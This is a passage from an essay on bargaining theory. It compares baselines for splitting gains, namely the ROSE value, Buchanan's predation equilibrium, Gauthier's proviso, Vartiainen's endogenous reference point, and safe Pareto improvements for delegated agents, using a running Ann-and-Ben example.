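This is the formula for the coco value, except that it uses what each party can extract instead of how far each can get ahead. Ben has no moves of his own, so Ann can extract the total minus his payoff:

| What Ann does | Total | Ben's payoff | What Ann can extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps | 4 | 5 | -1 |
| Harms | -7 | -6 | -1 |

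Harming Ben lowers the total along with his payoff, so it doesn't help Ann. She can extract at most 0. When Ben has the initiative, he can extract 4, because Ann would get 0 by acting selfishly. The ROSE value is therefore (0, 4). Ben pays Ann 1 to cover the cost of her help and keeps the whole gain.

Diffractor proves that when only one party can act and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only division that meets five requirements. One is that adding a button that destroys the other party's payoff doesn't change the division. Another is that the party who acts never loses by gaining options, an axiom that Diffractor gave up in the general case. The ROSE value also avoids sudden jumps. If Ann saves 1 by dumping rubbish, it gives her 1, compared with 5.5 when the fallback is an equilibrium.

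However, the ROSE value gives little to people who lose little by doing something useful. In a reader's example, a baker has already baked a loaf and can either hand it over or throw it away, and the ROSE price is one cent. If he telephoned the customer before baking, the price would still barely cover the ingredients. The result changes if nothing can happen until both parties agree on a price. Diffractor finds that an object worth 5 to its owner and 13 to a buyer then sells for 9. If we describe Ann's help as a sale of this kind, she and Ben get 2 each. The modeller has to decide who can act without the other's consent instead of choosing a fallback.

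Conditional threats can still benefit the person who makes them. A button that hurts Ben whatever he does lowers the total by as much as it lowers his payoff from his best selfish response. But if Ann can arrange to hurt him only when he responds selfishly, the total stays the same and she can extract more. Diffractor estimates that if carrying out a threat would gain its maker $10 and cost the victim $100, the maker can get about $10 by threatening. Another reader thought this reasonable, because someone who gives up a gain of $10 should get $10. This seems right when the gain comes from taking something useful, but less so when the maker designed the threat to collect the payment.

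If the parties can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE points. Unusually, a worse fallback often leaves these points unchanged. In Diffractor's example, two people have settled on an agreement and then discover that sharks will eat them if they disagree. They should keep the agreement, unless the old fallback limited how much one of them could ask for.

To extend the solution to larger groups, Diffractor first treated each group and its opponents as two large players and combined the results with the Shapley value. This fails for a house whose residents include a bomb that gets 0 if it explodes and -1 if it doesn't. Whichever group the bomb joins has to compensate it for not exploding, so nearly every group is worse off with it. Its share is therefore close to -1, which is less than it would get by exploding. The second and final version goes through the players in random order and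 lets each extract what it can, which guarantees everyone at least what they could secure alone.

### Buchanan's balance of predation and defence

Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask what rules people would agree to live by. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter from 1975, the economist James Buchanan starts with two people on an island without law. Each can produce food, guard it or steal the other's. At first he supposes that they leave each other alone. One puts in 6 units of effort and gets 10 units of bananas, and the other puts in 5 and gets 12. This can't last, because each would gain by raiding a peaceful neighbour. They put more effort into raiding and defence until neither would gain from a further change.

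Buchanan holds that this equilibrium is the only distinguishable position before any contract. Once they reach it, both parties can gain by agreeing to disarm a little, and he takes this agreement to be the beginning of law. The right to keep what one produces comes later, if at all, because people have to agree to it first.

For Ann and Ben, this gives the same fallback as Diffractor's equilibrium, since harming Ben brings no net benefit. The fallback is much harsher where predation is profitable. Buchanan accepts that the strong might seize nearly everything the weak produce. The weak might then agree to a contract of slavery, working for the strong in return for slightly more than bare subsistence.

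He considers whether the two might instead start from a position without predation. This position is simple and familiar, so they may well settle on it if both prefer it to the equilibrium. But someone who is bad at growing food and good at stealing it may be better off in the equilibrium than living on what he grows, in which case he would refuse.

### Gauthier's proviso

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects both Buchanan's starting point and John Harsanyi's, which is the threat point. His "proviso", adapted from Nozick's reading of John Locke, forbids people to better themselves by worsening the situation of others, except when they would otherwise worsen their own. Gauthier judges whether someone's situation has been worsened by comparing it with what they would have had without the interaction, which is roughly what they would have had if the other person had been absent.

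His story of masters and slaves shows the difference. The masters realise that whips and guards are expensive and offer to free the slaves if they go on serving voluntarily. Both sides gain, since the masters save money and the slaves avoid beatings. But the freed slaves then ask why they should keep serving.

Suppose there is one master and one slave. The slave's work is worth 10 to the master and costs the slave 3 in effort. Coercion costs the master 4 and hurts the slave by another 4. With voluntary work the total is 7, and they split the gain over the starting point equally:

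| Situation | Master | Slave | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion continues | 6 | -7 | 0 |
| They bargain from coercion | 10 | -3 | 0 |
| They bargain from each other's absence | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

If the master and slave bargain from a starting point that includes coercion, the freed slave works for nothing and gains only an end to the beatings. He would have 0 if he walked away, so he has no reason to keep the agreement unless the master can resume the beatings. Gauthier concludes that people will willingly keep a bargain only if its starting point was free of coercion.

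Buchanan has a good reply. The master gets 6 from coercion and only 3.5 from the bargain based on absence, so he won't agree to it while he has the power to coerce. Gauthier's argument is about what free people have reason to go on doing, and it doesn't explain how the slave becomes free.

Gauthier also has to justify his starting point for bargaining. Lehning's *Right Constraints?* quotes his remark that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". In Gauthier's theory, people bring rights to the contract rather than acquiring them through it, as they do in Buchanan's. This makes Gauthier's outcome fairer, but a critic can say that he assumed part of the morality he wanted to derive. Gauthier answers that others will cooperate only with people who can be relied on to respect these rights. That gives people a reason to respect the rights of useful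 partners, but only a weak reason to respect the rights of those who have nothing to offer.

Absence itself is also open to objection as a moral baseline. A passer-by who lets a child drown leaves her no worse off than if he had never come along. The same is true if he saves her and charges her parents everything they own. Most people think he has treated them badly in both cases, so a baseline of absence seems to require too little of him.

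Using absence as the baseline can also require too much. Buchanan observes that two people who share an island each get less from nature than they would alone. Ann and Ben have this problem with the well. If neither helps or harms the other, they have a total of 0, but the amounts each would have if the other didn't exist add up to 1. If Ann stops drawing water so that Ben can have his 1, she presumably falls below the 0 she would have if he didn't exist. Gauthier's exception might then allow her to keep drawing, which would make her idleness the baseline again.

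The absence baseline also gave the wrong answer in the case of Kagan's king, and in some cases it gives no answer. For example, nobody can say what a child would have had if her parents had never existed.

### A reference point chosen with the outcome

Another approach is to derive the fallback point within the theory. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen 2007) considers two roommates negotiating household rules in the only available flat in town. If they fail to agree, they still have to live together and will follow some pattern of behaviour, but nobody can say in advance which one. The problem therefore has a set of possible payoffs but no disagreement point.

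Vartiainen's rule selects a solution s and a reference point r from this set together. It chooses them to make the product

(s₁ − r₁) · (s₂ − r₂)

as large as possible, with neither person worse off at s than at r. He proves that this is the only rule that satisfies versions of Nash's four axioms, adapted to apply to both points. The solution s is what Nash would recommend if r were the disagreement point. The reference point r is what Nash's method would select if everyone's preferences were reversed and s were the disagreement point.

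Suppose the roommates can choose between rules worth (6, 2), (2, 6) and (0, 0), or toss a coin between them. The reference point is (0, 0) and the solution is (4, 4). If the third rule is worth (1, -3) instead, it becomes the reference point, and the solution moves to (6, 2). The first roommate gains because the worst arrangement is especially bad for the second. The method therefore avoids an arbitrary zero but still rewards people for having terrible possibilities available. This may be acceptable if the set contains only self-sustaining patterns of behaviour, as Vartiainen assumes for the roommates.

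His theorem also requires a bounded set of payoffs. Ann and Ben's set is unbounded because they can pay each other any amount, so the rule does not help them choose a split of the 4 units. Every split has a reference point 5.5 lower for each of them, and the product of their gains over that point is always the same.

### Improving on whatever would have happened

Another approach is to leave the default unknown and look for changes that are better than it for everyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, consider people who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each representative plays as well as possible. These people may be able to agree on different instructions, which limit the available strategies or tell the representatives to value some outcomes differently. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves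 everyone who sent a representative better off with certainty, however the representatives would have played by default.

Suppose Ann and Ben send agents to negotiate, and Ann has committed herself to harming Ben if the agents fail to agree. Ann and Ben could agree that she will do nothing after a failure instead, and tell both agents to treat this outcome as they would have treated the harm. The agents then bargain as before, so any price they would have agreed on stays the same. If they fail, Ann gets 0 instead of -1 and Ben gets 0 instead of -6.

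Nobody has to predict how often talks fail. If they fail a fifth of the time and Ben otherwise pays 5.5, the change raises Ann's average payoff from 3.4 to 3.6 and Ben's from -1.6 to -0.4. But the instructions to the agents are essential, because if the agents knew that failure had become harmless and acted on it, Ben's agent would hold out for a lower price, and the change might leave Ann worse off.

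This removes the damage that threats do when talks fail, but threats still influence the price. Ben still pays 5.5 if that is what his agent would have agreed to. If Ann simply promised never to harm him, Ben would get a better price, but this wouldn't be a safe Pareto improvement, because Ann's share would fall from 4.5 to 2.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) examine when such improvements are available through promises that others can check afterwards by watching the game, including "disarmament", a promise not to use certain actions. They note that proofs in this field usually assume that players avoid options that are worse whatever the others do, and that players play games with the same structure in the same way. The example with the agents relies on the second assumption, since relabelling idleness as harm leaves the structure of the negotiation unchanged.

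*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers an outsider who chooses which game a group will play. Each game may have several equilibria, so it is often unclear which game is better. The paper uses assumptions about how the outcomes of different games correspond to show, in some cases, that one game is better without predicting how the group will play either.

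There may also be several safe improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to use. After failed talks, Ann could idle, help for a price of 2 or help for a price of 4. All three are better for both than harm, but Ann prefers the highest price and Ben doesn't. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study this problem for computer programs that can make their actions depend on one another's code. They find conditions under which each player can guarantee himself a minimum payoff. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that this minimum is what the player would get from the efficient agreement he likes least.

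If the possible prices for Ann's help run from 1 to 5, each player's worst agreement is worth 0 to them, so the guarantee is (0, 0). An earlier version of the paper, *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024), explains that the guarantee can't be higher because a player who is confident enough of getting his favourite agreement won't accept anything that rules it out. The guarantee depends on which agreements count as possible. If Ann's threat makes prices of up to 11 possible, Ben's worst agreement is worth -6 to him, and the guarantee no longer protects him.

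### Ann and Ben compared

Ann helps Ben under every baseline in the table, and the total is always 4; only Ben's payment changes. "Required help" means that Ann has already promised to help for free, so they have nothing left to negotiate. In the other rows, Ben pays for her help. The ROSE figures assume that Ann can act without Ben's consent.

| Baseline | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | Ben pays |
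|---|---|---|---|
| Required help | -1 | 5 | 0 |
| ROSE value | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Absence | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Idleness or equilibrium | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Chosen threat | 4.5 | -0.5 | 5.5 |
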